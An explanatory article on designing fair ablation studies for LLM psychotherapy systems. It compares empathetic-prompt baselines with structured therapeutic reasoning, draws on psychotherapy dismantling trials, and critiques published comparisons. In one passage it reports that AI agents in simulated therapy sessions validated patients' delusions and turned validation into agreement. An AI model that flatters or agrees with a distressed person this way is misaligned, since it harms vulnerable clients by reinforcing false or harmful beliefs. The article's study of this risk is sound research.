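# Designing ablation baselines for LLM psychotherapy systems: empathetic prompts versus structured therapeutic reasoning

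## What an LLM counselling system is made of and what an ablation compares

An LLM counselling system is software that uses a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, to talk with people about their distress. Some are general-purpose chatbots that people use this way. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) estimate that these users numbered roughly 13 to 17 million adults and 5.4 million young people in the United States as of 2025. Others are research systems and products that developers build for counselling, usually with one or more schools of psychotherapy written into them. To show that adding therapy to a model helps, developers compare their system with a simpler one, often a model with a short instruction to be empathetic.

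An *ablation* is a comparison in which researchers remove or replace one component of a system and keep everything else the same. The *baseline* is the condition they compare the system against. A counselling system has many components, and a developer who moves from a plain prompt to a structured system tends to change several at once.

### From a client's message to a reply

When a client types "I'm a burden on other people", the software adds other text before sending the message to the model. It starts with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions about the role the model should play and is usually invisible to the client. In an *empathetic-prompt baseline*, these instructions amount to little more than "listen, validate, support". The software also includes the conversation history, because an LLM retains nothing from one reply to the next unless the earlier text is sent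 again. A plain system adds nothing else before the model generates its reply.

Structured systems add more steps before the model replies. Some use retrieval, in which the software searches a collection of therapy texts, or notes from past sessions, and pastes the relevant passages into the prompt. Some use *routing*, which automatically chooses an *orientation* (a school of psychotherapy) or technique. Many have the model write a *reasoning chain*, in which it analyses the client and plans before replying.

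TheraMind, an agent that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TheraMind*, built for counselling over several sessions, has an unusually explicit parts list. A classifier labels the client's emotion, its intensity on a scale from 0 to 1, and the client's attitude, which is either cooperative or resistant. For the sample message the labels might be shame, 0.7 and cooperative. A memory step then searches the earlier sessions and returns a summary, or nothing if nothing is relevant. Here it might return the fact that the client recently refused a lift to hospital so as not to bother a sister. From the emotional labels the system picks a response strategy, such as a supportive or a challenging one. From the therapy in use and the session so far it identifies the current phase of treatment. Only then does the LLM write to the client. In the paper's notation:

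Rₜ ~ G( · | Uₜ, Hₜ₋₁, Tₖ, σₜ, Pₜ, Mₜ)

The LLM, *G*, generates the reply *R* at turn *t* from the client's message *U*, the session history *H*, the therapy *T* for session *k*, the strategy *σ*, the phase *P* and the memory summary *M*. A plain chatbot uses only the message, the history and its system prompt.

TheraMind chooses its first therapy from the client's intake profile and reviews that choice after each session. One module scores how well the therapy worked, and another uses the score and the transcript to decide whether to keep the therapy or pick a new one. Hu and colleagues give the example of a client who hardly engages with cognitive behavioural techniques, for whom a more client-centred approach might work better. According to *PsychEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI counsellors, most existing models either keep to one therapy, usually cognitive behavioural therapy, or cannot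 switch strategies to suit the client.

In *Beyond Empathy*, Hu, Si and colleagues (2025) generated a dataset for PsyLLM, a counselling model. Its reasoning chains average about 1,593 tokens (word fragments), roughly three times the replies' average of about 519. *EFT-CoT* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the chain among eight LLM agents, which start with the client's bodily sensations and emotions, move on to beliefs and unmet needs, and finish with a kinder version of the client's story. The framework in *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026) is more restrictive. It lays out the links between the client's situation, thoughts and feelings, then limits the model to validation and reflection, Socratic questioning, or alternative perspectives.

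Systems also differ in how developers adapt the model for therapy. With *prompting*, they write instructions in ordinary text and leave the model unchanged. With *fine-tuning*, they train it further on example conversations, which changes its parameters. PsyLLM, for example, is the openly available model Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 18,852 dialogues. With *preference training*, they use replies ranked by people or other models to make the better kind more likely.

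The route affects how hard an ablation is. A developer can delete a line from a prompt in seconds, but removing a therapy from a fine-tuned model means rebuilding the training data and retraining. A chain can also influence a system that no longer writes one. Du and colleagues used their eight agents to produce training data, then fine-tuned a single model that answers without spelling out the steps.

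### Five therapies and one message

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) works on the links between thoughts, feelings and actions. The clinical reference work StatPearls describes automatic thoughts, which are immediate, unexamined interpretations of events. They may contain errors such as mind reading (assuming one knows what others think) or emotional reasoning (taking a feeling as proof), and they may stem from a core belief such as "I am unlovable". A CBT therapist would treat the sample message as an automatic thought and ask about a specific occasion: "When did that last go through your mind? What had your sister said or done, and could anything else explain it?"

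Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) aims to change how a person relates to thoughts, rather than correct them, so that they have less influence over what the person does, according to the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's *The Six Core Processes of ACT*. In one technique, defusion, the client labels the thought as a thought. A reply might be, "So you're having the thought that you're a burden. If it came along with you on Saturday, what would you still want to do with your sister?" The reply includes the question about Saturday because ACT treats defusion as a means to acting on one's values.

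A person-centred therapist would give no advice. StatPearls' *Person-Centered Therapy (Rogerian Therapy)* (2023) lists the therapist's core attitudes as accurate empathy, genuineness and unconditional positive regard. A typical technique is reflection, or restating the feeling behind the client's words: "It feels as if you cost people something just by needing them." The client then decides where the conversation goes next.

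Of the five orientations, the person-centred one is closest to an empathetic prompt, though the two can differ a good deal in practice. Hu and colleagues' PsyLLM paper shows an older counselling model answering a Black woman who felt that people were always watching her for mistakes. The model offered sympathy and then suggested a therapist, yoga, meditation and time in nature. The reply was kind, but a person-centred supervisor would object to nearly all of it.

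Psychodynamic therapy looks for patterns outside the client's awareness, often rooted in early relationships. It also attends to transference, which StatPearls' *Psychodynamic Therapy* (2024) describes as clients redirecting feelings about important people in their lives onto the therapist. A psychodynamic therapist might reply, "I wonder how old that feeling is. Did needing help seem like too much when you were a child?" Some sessions later, the therapist might ask whether the client worries about being a burden in the therapy as well.

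A solution-focused therapist would have little reason to ask that question. *Solution Focused Therapy Treatment Manual for Working with Individuals* (Beauchemin, De Jong and colleagues, 2025) directs attention to the future the client wants and to exceptions, the times when the problem was absent or milder. It also warns therapists against assuming a hidden meaning behind the client's words. A solution-focused therapist might reply, "Was there an hour this week when you felt less like a burden? What was different about it?" The therapist might then ask the client to rate their progress from 0 to 10 and describe what one point higher would look like.

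People who are suicidal often describe themselves as a burden, so a careful therapist of any of these orientations would also find out whether the client is thinking about suicide.

Done well, all five replies take the feeling seriously, invite the client to work with the therapist, and fit into some believable account of how talking might help. Features like these, which most therapies share, are called *common factors*. A *specific ingredient* is a technique particular to one therapy, such as the evidence question in CBT or the exceptions question in solution-focused therapy. Researchers have long disagreed about how much each contributes. According to StatPearls, critics of person-centred therapy hold that what works in it is characteristic of all good therapy. If common factors account for most of the benefit, a model with a decent empathetic prompt may already supply most of what a text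 conversation can, and adding an orientation would help little. If specific ingredients matter, the structured system should do better, at least with clients whom the technique suits. Researchers face the same problem when they choose a control condition for trials of human psychotherapy.

### Warmth, fidelity and the client's welfare

*Fidelity* is how faithfully a therapist follows a treatment protocol (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Therapy Supervision*). Steenstra and colleagues add that assessing it requires looking at how well the therapist carries out the techniques as well as how often. The *therapeutic alliance* is the bond between client and therapist, together with their agreement on the goals of the therapy and the tasks they will do to reach them.

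*Therapeutic alignment*, a broader idea than alliance, is the extent to which a system's conduct serves the client's welfare by sound therapeutic means. The two need separate names because a client can have a strong bond with a system that is harming them. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase more narrowly, for training that balances several therapeutic aims, such as empathy and patient autonomy, with safety.

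A model might answer the sample message with "I'm so sorry you feel that way. You are not a burden. The people who love you are lucky to have you, and I'm always here." This response is warm but scores close to zero as CBT. The model tells the client that the thought is false, without evidence, and finds out nothing about when it arises or what keeps it going. *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* argues more generally that a model that goes straight to an empathetic response skips the formulation, the working account of the client's difficulty on which CBT depends.

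This kind of low fidelity may do no harm on a single bad evening. It is more worrying if the client returns every night for the same reassurance, or if validation becomes agreement, as in "It takes courage to admit how much you've been asking of people." Steenstra and colleagues ran 369 simulated sessions on alcohol use disorder with six AI agents and observed agents validating the simulated patients' delusions. They argue that harm in therapy seldom comes from one toxic reply and more often builds up over many turns.

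Beikzadeh and colleagues measured the gap between warmth and safety by training one version of a model on preferences for empathy alone and another on preferences for empathy and safety together. An LLM playing 50 patient personas then picked the better of two replies to each of 600 questions. The empathy-only version won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy and 47.8% on safety, while the version trained on both won 77.6% and 62.6%. These are win rates against the other models in the study, so 47.8% means that the most empathetic model had no advantage on safety, not that half its replies were dangerous.

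The PsyLLM results show a similar pattern. Safety scores correlated at only 0.33 with scores for empathy and insight, while empathy and support correlated at 0.70. Safety had the shortest scale of the four, with a maximum of 1, which may partly explain the weak correlations.

Replies can also fail in the opposite direction, by using recognisable CBT techniques without enough tact. To a client who has just confessed to something shameful, "That is mind reading, a cognitive distortion. Please list three pieces of evidence against it" may well sound like a telling-off. Du and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined client who feels about to collapse into "a pile of mud". A CBT-style reply labels this catastrophizing and prescribes a counting exercise, and the client withdraws. They wrote both sides of the exchange to show the appeal of emotion-focused therapy, so it is not evidence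 against CBT, which a competent therapist would deliver with more tact.

StatPearls reports that human psychodynamic therapists who overused interpretation met more hostility and less warmth from patients than those who used it judiciously, though hostile patients may also lead therapists to interpret more.

The starkest example comes from ACT, where one defusion technique is to thank your mind for an interesting thought. Suggesting this to someone who thinks "I'm a burden" and has started planning a suicide would follow the method but could be disastrous.

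Discomfort alone is a poor sign of harm. Steenstra and colleagues point out that painful memories and passing hopelessness can be a necessary part of getting better, so a reply that leaves the client sadder for an hour may be no worse than a reassuring one.

### What an ablation can isolate

Removing the memory summary *M* from the TheraMind formula and leaving the other terms unchanged is an ablation of memory. If the whole agent is instead replaced with a different company's chatbot, the experiment compares two systems, and a difference in their scores could come from any term or from the model *G* itself.

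The PsyLLM experiments include both kinds of comparison. Hu and colleagues first compared PsyLLM with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. An LLM judge gave PsyLLM an average score of 0.607 out of 1 and GPT-4o 0.555. The two systems differ in underlying model and training data, among other things, so this comparison does not show that therapeutic reasoning caused the gap. For the ablation, the researchers regenerated the training data without therapy guidance and fine-tuned again, and the score fell from 0.778 to 0.697. Without diagnostic guidance, it fell to 0.740.

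This is much better evidence that the guidance had an effect, although its size is hard to interpret. The judge scored the ablated versions side by side, and such scores mean little outside their own comparison. For example, the same base model with the full dataset scored 0.778 here and 0.662 in a separate analysis of data volume.

Even a clean removal can take away more than the developer intended. If a judge prefers the CBT question about the sister to the reassuring reply, the cause might be the CBT, but it might also be a longer and more careful prompt, the extra computation used by a reasoning chain, or a longer reply. A *matched control* keeps these incidental features and lacks only the component under test, so researchers can tell these explanations apart.

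An ablation cannot show whether the reply the judge prefers helps the client, who may be no less lonely the next morning. When a structured system beats an empathetic prompt, researchers therefore need to find out both what caused the difference and whether it matters to a client who typed "I'm a burden on other people".

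## Deciding which difference the study must isolate

The claim "our system is better" can't be tested until it specifies what the system is better than, for whom, and on what measure. For example, a study could test the claim that adding a reasoning chain to a system that already routes between therapeutic orientations raises clinicians' ratings of the conversations by at least 0.3 points out of 5, with the same model and simulated clients in both conditions.

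Developers tend to omit "to a system that already routes between orientations" from that sentence. The phrase matters because the same reasoning chain may help a bare prompt a lot and a finished system hardly at all. The 0.3 matters too, because reasoning chains cost money and keep the client waiting. A developer should decide before the study what size of gain would justify both.

### Six conditions on one model

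A developer can build up to a full structured system in six conditions, each adding or changing one thing. The underlying model, its settings, the safety instructions and the clients stay the same throughout.

| Condition | What the model works from | What the difference from the row above estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The client's messages and the conversation history, with no counselling instruction | – |
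| 1 | The same, plus a prompt to listen, validate and support | The effect of asking for empathy |
| 2 | The same, plus a text describing several therapies and their techniques | The effect of supplying therapy knowledge as text |
| 3 | The same, plus an instruction to work in one named orientation with every client | The effect of committing to that orientation |
| 4 | The same, except that a router names the orientation for each client | The effect of choosing the orientation to suit the client |
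| 5 | The same, plus a reasoning chain before each reply | The effect of writing out an analysis first |

It is hard to keep the rest of the prompt the same between conditions. In condition 2, the prompt might contain a page on each of five therapies, and the model is free to use any of them or none. In condition 3, the developer adds "work as a cognitive behavioural therapist" and may be tempted to delete the other four pages, which now look useless. The two conditions would then differ in prompt length as well as in the commitment to CBT. Even if the developer keeps those pages, most steps from one condition to the next add words or computation, so each of these steps needs its own matched control before anyone attributes an improvement to its therapeutic content.

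Condition 0 already includes some treatment, because a modern LLM has learned from a great deal of writing about therapy and its developer has usually trained it to be considerate. Without instructions, it may answer "I'm a burden on other people" with something kind and even a decent question. A small gap between conditions 0 and 1 would therefore mean that the model needs no prompting to sound empathetic, not that empathy is useless. Similarly, the gap between conditions 1 and 2 measures the value of giving the model a text on therapy, which is less than the value of knowing about therapy because the model already has some of that knowledge.

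Published comparisons often include only the two ends, the full system and the empathetic prompt. If *Yₖ* is the average score in condition *k*, the difference between them is a sum of four steps:

Y₅ − Y₁ = (Y₂ − Y₁) + (Y₃ − Y₂) + (Y₄ − Y₃) + (Y₅ − Y₄)

Suppose the full system wins by 0.8 points. The steps might be 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, in which case a few pages of text produced the whole gain and the router and the chain added nothing. They might also be 0.5, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, in which case committing to one orientation made the conversations worse and the other components made up for it. A study with only the two end conditions would measure 0.8 in both cases, and its readers would probably credit the component named in the title.

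Comparing the two complete systems still helps a buyer choose between them. Similarly, Watkins and Newbold (2020) argue in *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* that randomly assigning patients to two complete treatments in a clinical trial is the best way to learn which works better, but that it tests all the components of each treatment together.

### Adding components, removing them and crossing them

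The six conditions form an additive design, which starts with a minimal system and adds components. A subtractive design starts with the full system and removes one component at a time. Psychotherapy researchers call this dismantling, and most machine-learning ablations take this form. The two designs give the same answer if each component contributes a fixed amount regardless of what else is present, but their answers can differ greatly if components interact.

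Take just two components, an orientation and a reasoning chain, and two invented sets of scores out of 10:

| | Neither | Orientation only | Chain only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components that need each other | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Components that do the same job | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.2 |

In the first row, adding the chain to the plain prompt raises the score by 0.1, while removing it from the full system lowers the score by 1.3. A developer who started from the plain prompt would drop the chain, and one who started from the full system would call it essential, though both would be right about the comparison they ran. The second row reverses the pattern, with a gain of 1.1 from adding the chain to the plain prompt and a loss of only 0.2 from removing it from the full system. This might happen if either component alone is enough to make the model ask a careful question before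 consoling anyone.

The size of the disagreement is the interaction, which is the score with both components, minus the two scores with only one component, plus the score with neither. It is 1.2 in the first row and −0.9 in the second. The interaction is also why the drops in a subtractive study should not be added up. In the first row, removing the orientation lowers the score by 1.4 and removing the chain lowers it by 1.3. These drops total 2.7, but the full system scores only 1.5 points higher than the plain prompt. The drops in the PsyLLM ablation should not be added up either, since each is the effect of removing one kind of guidance while the other stays in place.

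The order in which components are added also matters. *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?* (Bell, Marcus and Goodlad, 2013) cites an earlier commentary's warning that patients often improve most in the first weeks, so whichever component comes first looks strongest. Rating scales can have a similar effect. If an empathetic prompt already scores 4.5 out of 5, all later additions combined can raise the score by at most half a point.

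A factorial design tests interactions by including every combination of the components. Therapy text can be absent or present, the orientation absent, fixed or routed, and the chain absent or present, which makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, each built on the empathetic prompt. Conditions 1 to 5 cover only five of them. Routing and the fixed orientation must be levels of the same factor because a router needs orientations to choose from. Watkins and Newbold likewise advise choosing components that researchers can deliver independently.

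The design needs fewer participants than its number of conditions suggests. *Components of smartphone cognitive-behavioural therapy for subthreshold depression among 1093 university students* (Sakata, Toyomoto and colleagues, 2022) crossed five CBT skills in an app, giving 32 combinations with about 34 students in each. To estimate the effect of cognitive restructuring, the skill of questioning and revising negative thoughts, the study compared all 544 students who had it with all 549 who did not. It used the same 1,093 students to estimate the effect of each of the other four skills.

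Even so, the number of combinations doubles with each extra component, so a fractional factorial design tests only a chosen subset. Watkins and Newbold's IMPROVE-2 trial, which enrolled 767 adults with depression, tested seven components of internet-delivered CBT in 32 combinations instead of 128. With this smaller design, the researchers could not separate the effect of a single component from certain interactions among several others. They had to assume that those interactions were negligible, which is usually reasonable but sometimes wrong.

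If a counselling system consists of prompts, running all twelve combinations takes little more than a few days of computing, and a full factorial is worth running whenever components might help or duplicate one another. For a fine-tuned system, each combination may need its own dataset and training run. A developer who can't run them all can add three conditions to the original six: the chain on the empathetic prompt alone, the full system with a fixed orientation, and the full system without the therapy text. The first shows the chain's effect at the bottom of the series as well as at the top, and the other two supply the missing subtractive comparisons. If only one component is in dispute, two conditions and a good matched control are enough.

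Finding no interaction is weak evidence that none exists. *Dismantling cognitive-behaviour therapy for panic disorder* is a meta-analysis that estimates the effects of CBT's components by pooling trials of different combinations. It reports no detectable interactions but adds that its data were too sparse to rule them out.

### The controls that psychotherapy researchers tried

Psychotherapy researchers have long faced this problem. According to *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019), Saul Rosenzweig noticed in 1936 that rival therapies got similar results and suggested that they worked through what they had in common. Researchers still call this idea the Dodo bird verdict because Rosenzweig quoted the Dodo in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, who declares after a race that everybody has won and all must have prizes. Testing the idea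 means comparing therapy with something else, and researchers have argued about the right comparison for much of the field's history.

The easiest comparison is a waiting list, where half the patients start treatment now and the other half start when the trial ends. Any difference between the groups combines the effect of the techniques with the effects of having someone to talk to and expecting to get better. *Towards person-centered care in global mental health* observes that nearly all trials of psychosocial interventions use an inactive comparison of this kind. A counselling system that beats a waiting list may work no better than condition 1 would have.

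An attention placebo gives patients contact with a therapist without the technique being tested. For example, a therapist might meet them weekly to talk about their lives while avoiding anything that CBT would count as treatment. But placebos also tend to be worse in ways unrelated to technique. Watkins and Newbold list fewer or shorter sessions, less therapist training and a narrower range of permitted topics. A patient who wants to discuss their marriage may well notice that something is missing if the therapist has to keep to neutral subjects.

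In a 2003 meta-analysis, Baskin and colleagues tested how much this matters by separating placebos that matched the therapy in structure from those that did not. Therapies clearly beat the mismatched placebos, but Watkins and Newbold summarise the differences between therapies and structurally equivalent placebos as negligible. Much of the benefit that earlier trials credited to technique may have come from the handicaps of the control. Researchers can easily build the same handicaps into a baseline prompt, for example by limiting it to two-sentence replies or forgetting to let it ask questions.

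However, a placebo with equal time, equally trained therapists, freedom of topic and a believable rationale becomes hard to distinguish from a therapy. Supportive counselling is a borderline case. The counsellor listens, reflects and encourages but teaches no particular technique, which makes it the closest human counterpart to the empathetic-prompt baseline. Cuijpers and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which CBT for depression outperformed supportive therapy by only 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. They also describe an attempt to divide up the improvement of depressed patients, which attributed about a third to factors outside therapy, half to common factors and a sixth to specific ones. They advise great caution with these estimates because the researchers' preference for one treatment, known as allegiance, heavily influenced the results.

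Other trials compare genuine therapies with each other instead of with placebos. *A meta-analysis of outcome studies comparing bona fide psychotherapies* (Wampold, Mondin and colleagues, 1997) pooled such trials and found differences scattered around zero, as the Dodo bird verdict predicts. The equivalent for software is to run condition 3 twice, once with a CBT instruction and once with, say, a psychodynamic one. A tie would suggest that the choice between those two orientations makes little difference. It would not show whether either improves on an empathetic prompt, since no one in such a study receives that prompt.

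### The dismantling trials and the dispute over common factors

The best-known attempt to separate a therapy's components is Jacobson and Dobson's *A component analysis of cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression* (1996). The researchers randomly assigned 150 outpatients with major depression to three versions of cognitive therapy, 50 to each. The first group received only behavioural activation, which helps people plan and carry out rewarding activities. The second also learned to challenge automatic thoughts. The third received the full treatment, including work on core beliefs. The three groups did about equally well at the end of treatment and at follow-up.

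The trial could not quite show that the cognitive part of cognitive therapy was unnecessary, though some readers concluded that it was. With 50 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.56 standard deviations or more, which is a lot to expect from one component. The trial also covered only three of the eight possible combinations, and Watkins and Newbold add that every patient received behavioural activation. It therefore could not test behavioural activation, and it tested challenging thoughts only as an addition to behavioural activation. Conditions 1 to 5 have the same gap. They all include the empathetic instruction, so only the comparison with condition 0 tests it. Later evidence has been favourable to behavioural activation. *Is Behavioral Activation (BA) More Effective than Cognitive Therapy (CT) in Severe Depression?* (Lorenzo-Luaces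 and Dobson, 2019) reports that a 2006 trial even suggested that behavioural activation works better than cognitive therapy for severe depression, though no one had replicated that finding.

A single trial of this size is weak evidence, so Ahn and Wampold (2001), in *Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients?*, pooled 27 comparisons between a fuller and a thinner version of a therapy, from studies published in the 1990s. The average difference was −0.20 standard deviations, in favour of the thinner versions, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.15. The results varied no more than would be expected by chance. Ahn and Wampold concluded that the components theorists consider important are not what makes therapy work.

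Bell and colleagues repeated the exercise with 66 studies and 3,244 participants, and analysed the two designs separately:

| Design | Studies | Difference at end of treatment | Difference at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component added | 36 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Component removed | 30 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

These differences are in units of standard deviations on measures of the problem under treatment, and only those in the top row were statistically significant. Extra contact does not seem to explain them, since studies that kept the number of sessions equal found about the same benefit at the end of treatment as studies that did not. However, Cuijpers and colleagues report that a later reanalysis using methods suited to repeated measurements did not reproduce the follow-up result.

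Redundancy between components could explain why adding one helps when removing one does no harm. Bell and colleagues favour another explanation, that researchers add a component when they expect it to work and often remove one when they suspect it is superfluous. Ten of the 30 dismantling studies concerned eye movement desensitization and reprocessing, in which patients move their eyes while recalling a trauma, and many of those ten seem to have been designed to show that the eye movements were unnecessary. The developer of a counselling system is in the same position as a researcher who adds a component. A developer who has spent a year on a router hopes that it works and has had far more practice at improving it than at improving the baseline.

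These findings could mean that common factors produce most of the benefit of therapy. Rival therapies have similar outcomes, well-matched placebos do nearly as well, supportive counselling comes close to CBT, and a therapy seems to remain effective without a part that its inventors thought vital. If the same holds for software, clients would notice little difference between conditions 1 and 5.

On the other reading, the trials were too small to detect a difference. Bell and colleagues calculate that their average study, with 23 people per group, could reliably detect only an effect of 0.84 or more, which is larger than the typical gap of 0.48 between a therapy and a placebo. Watkins and Newbold put the smallest difference that matters to depressed patients at 0.24, which would take 274 people per group to detect. Cuijpers and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 16 component studies of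 depression in which only one trial had more than 19% of the participants it needed. That trial added emotion regulation training to CBT and found a benefit. The pooled difference between full and partial treatments was small but statistically significant, at 0.21, although only one of the 16 studies had a low risk of bias.

Some specific ingredients do have detectable effects on particular problems. *Dismantling Psychological Interventions for Youth with Complex Trauma* estimated that exposure, in which patients confront traumatic memories in safety, reduced post-traumatic stress symptoms by 0.85 standard deviations. The interval ran from 0.06 to 1.60, so the true effect might be slight. No component had a clear effect on depression.

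Sakata and colleagues' trial is large enough to bear on the dispute. None of the five skills made a detectable difference to depression after eight weeks. The estimates ranged from 0.04 in favour of a skill to 0.06 against, and the confidence intervals exclude any benefit above about 0.16. Students in all groups improved by about two points on a 27-point scale. However, their initial symptoms were mild, everyone had received a lesson on stress and CBT, and the average module took 27 minutes. The trial also had no untreated group, so it can't show how many students would have recovered anyway. It is good evidence that small doses of these skills are interchangeable for people with mild symptoms, but weak evidence about a full course of therapy for people who are more severely ill.

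The same study also found that students who received cognitive restructuring or assertiveness training got better at those skills, yet were no less depressed than the others. An AI counsellor could likewise score higher on fidelity to technique, and even teach clients something, without relieving their distress.

Cuijpers and colleagues judge that it is still unknown whether therapies work through common factors, specific factors or both. They add that even exactly equal outcomes across therapies would not answer the question, because different treatments could achieve the same result in different ways. That seems right, and a developer can roughly expect any one component to have a small effect on symptoms, probably between 0 and 0.3 standard deviations, with exceptions where a technique closely fits the problem. A claim that a router or a reasoning chain has greatly improved outcomes therefore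 needs strong evidence.

Bell and colleagues note that both groups in a component study receive specific ingredients, so a null result does not show that common factors are enough. Similarly, a tie between conditions 4 and 5 means the chain added nothing detectable to a routed system. Finding out whether an empathetic prompt would have done as well requires a comparison with condition 1.

### What changes when the therapist is software

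Human therapists cannot forget their training, so one who has practised CBT for ten years may bring it into the supportive-listening arm of a trial, for example by raising an eyebrow or asking a probing question when a client says "everyone would be better off without me". Watkins and Newbold delivered their components over the internet partly to prevent this, since fixed modules and closely limited written feedback give therapists less room to mix treatments.

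With an LLM, a developer can delete the therapy text from the prompt, check that the rest is unchanged, and run the conversation again. A simulated client can also talk to all twelve versions of the system, starting from the same profile and first message each time, so a study can compare each client with itself. Jacobson and Dobson could give each patient only one treatment, so differences between patients added noise to their comparison of treatments. One run per simulated client is still not enough, because the conversations diverge after the first reply and the same prompt produces different text on different runs.

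Even with the text deleted, the model may still use CBT techniques it learned in training. In condition 1, for example, it may ask "What makes you think your sister sees you that way?" without being told to. If it does so often, the baseline already includes part of the treatment, and a tie between conditions 1 and 2 would be poor evidence that cognitive techniques are useless. Researchers can check for this by counting the techniques in the baseline transcripts. A developer who wants a baseline without CBT could forbid the model to use it, but that would create the kind of restricted placebo that made therapies look too good in Baskin's meta-analysis.

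Because LLM systems are easy to rerun, a study can also measure very small differences in text ratings with great precision. Detecting a small benefit to clients still takes a large trial. If a reasoning chain helps real clients by 0.14 standard deviations, the average end-of-treatment effect that Bell and colleagues found for an added component, a trial would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

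## Writing a fair empathetic-prompt baseline

A prompt to listen, validate and support can be one sentence or a full page, and its wording can determine the result of the comparison. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo one sentence in their plain condition, "You are a supportive and encouraging counsellor." In the structured condition, the same model received a prompt of a few hundred words, which told it to reflect the client's words back twice before each question and work through seven questions in order, from the client's main difficulty to a first step. Fifteen counselling experts rated six simulated sessions per condition without knowing which condition each came from. On average, they gave the structured sessions 3.22 out of 5 overall and the plain ones 2.39.

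The structured prompt also discouraged advice and limited each reflection to one sentence. Directiveness was one of the experts' main complaints about the sessions, and a rule against advice might reduce it even without a sequence of questions. The gap in ratings might have been smaller if the plain prompt had included that rule. Kiuchi and colleagues compared two complete prompts, so they offer the double reflection only as a plausible reason for the higher ratings.

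### How published studies worded their plain conditions

Some "simple" prompts already specify a type of therapy. *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ClientCAST, which uses simulated clients to assess AI therapists. The paper's simple prompt instructs the model to play a psychotherapist "utilizing motivational interviewing techniques", a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for change. It also calls for affirmations and reflection, short replies, and no more than one question at a time. The prompt suited the paper's purpose, which was to compare four models, but a developer who used it as an empathetic baseline would be comparing one therapy with another.

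Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, modelled their prompt on ones that people had shared in Reddit mental health forums. It begins "Act as if you're a professional therapist" and asks for "evidence-based therapy" without naming a specific kind. For their main analysis, they adapted it for motivational interviewing. The general version is a reasonable picture of what users were typing at the time, but it too asks the model to provide therapy.

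Papers about fine-tuned systems often use a model with no extra counselling training as the plain condition. Du and colleagues, for example, compared their emotion-focused model with the unmodified Qwen-2.5-7B. Fine-tuning teaches a model the length, layout and tone of its training examples as well as their therapy, so any of these could explain why the fine-tuned model does better. A fairer baseline would be the same model fine-tuned on an equal number of warm, well-written replies that use no therapy method. PsyLLM's developers came close to this in their ablation by regenerating the training data without therapy guidance.

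### PsychoLexTherapy and its baselines

*PsycholexTherapy* (Abbasi and Naderi, 2025) compares plain prompting with structured reasoning. Its system, PsychoLexTherapy, is designed for Persian speakers and uses Gemma-3 4B, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. For each message, the system chooses between CBT, person-centred therapy and reality therapy, which looks at unmet needs and the choices people make to meet them. It then follows a fixed reasoning path for that therapy. The CBT path, for instance, identifies automatic thoughts, infers the emotions and behaviour that follow from them, works out a more balanced thought and a more helpful behaviour, and turns all this into a reply.

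The simplest baseline was a generic empathetic prompt that required the model to acknowledge the user's emotions, reflect them warmly and offer a hopeful perspective, and allowed it to suggest small coping steps. A second baseline added the therapy selector. A third, Empathy Chain, had the model reason about emotions, triggers and needs before replying. In the fourth, Empathic Agents, one agent per therapy drafted a reply and criticised the other agents' replies, and a final agent combined the best parts.

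Abbasi and Naderi tested all five conditions on single questions from Persian counselling forums. GPT-5 scored the replies on nine criteria, and three psychology graduate students ranked them from 1 (best) to 5:

| Condition | Empathy | "Therapeutic alignment" | Reported mean of nine criteria | Students' mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 3.12 | 1.24 | 3.15 | 3.25 |
| Simple prompt with selector | 3.96 | 2.50 | 3.67 | 3.20 |
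| Empathy Chain | 2.43 | 1.70 | 6.19 | 3.16 |
| Empathic Agents | 5.42 | 7.92 | 6.45 | 2.00 |
| PsychoLexTherapy | 6.25 | 8.34 | 7.24 | 1.43 |

Some of these numbers can't be right. The nine scores for Empathy Chain average about 2.2, not the reported 6.19, and those for the simple prompt average 2.8, not 3.15. A few scores on other criteria are as low as 0.42, although the scale starts at 1. When judges rank five systems without ties, the mean ranks must add up to 15, but the reported ones add up to 13.04. Both GPT-5 and the students rate PsychoLexTherapy and Empathic Agents highest, so the order at the top is probably correct, but we can put little trust in the exact gaps between systems.

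"Therapeutic alignment", the metric with the largest gap, is also the least fair to the simple prompt. Abbasi and Naderi define it as consistency with the reasoning path of the selected therapy, which is closer to a measure of fidelity than of the client's welfare. The simple prompt selects no therapy, so it is almost certain to score low.

They also tested whole conversations, this time with and without a memory module that keeps a summary of the client. GPT-5's scores, averaged over 14 criteria, form a small factorial design:

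| | Plain prompt | Selector and reasoning paths |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history only | 5.43 | 6.99 |
| With the memory module | 6.34 | 8.14 |

The selector and reasoning paths raised the average score by 1.56 points without the memory module and by 1.80 with it. Eight of the criteria concern the substance of the conversation, such as empathy, accuracy and personalisation, and the other six concern language, such as fluency, clarity and variety. Without the memory module, the average gain was 1.0 points on the substance criteria and 2.3 on the language criteria. With it, the gains were 0.9 and 3.0.

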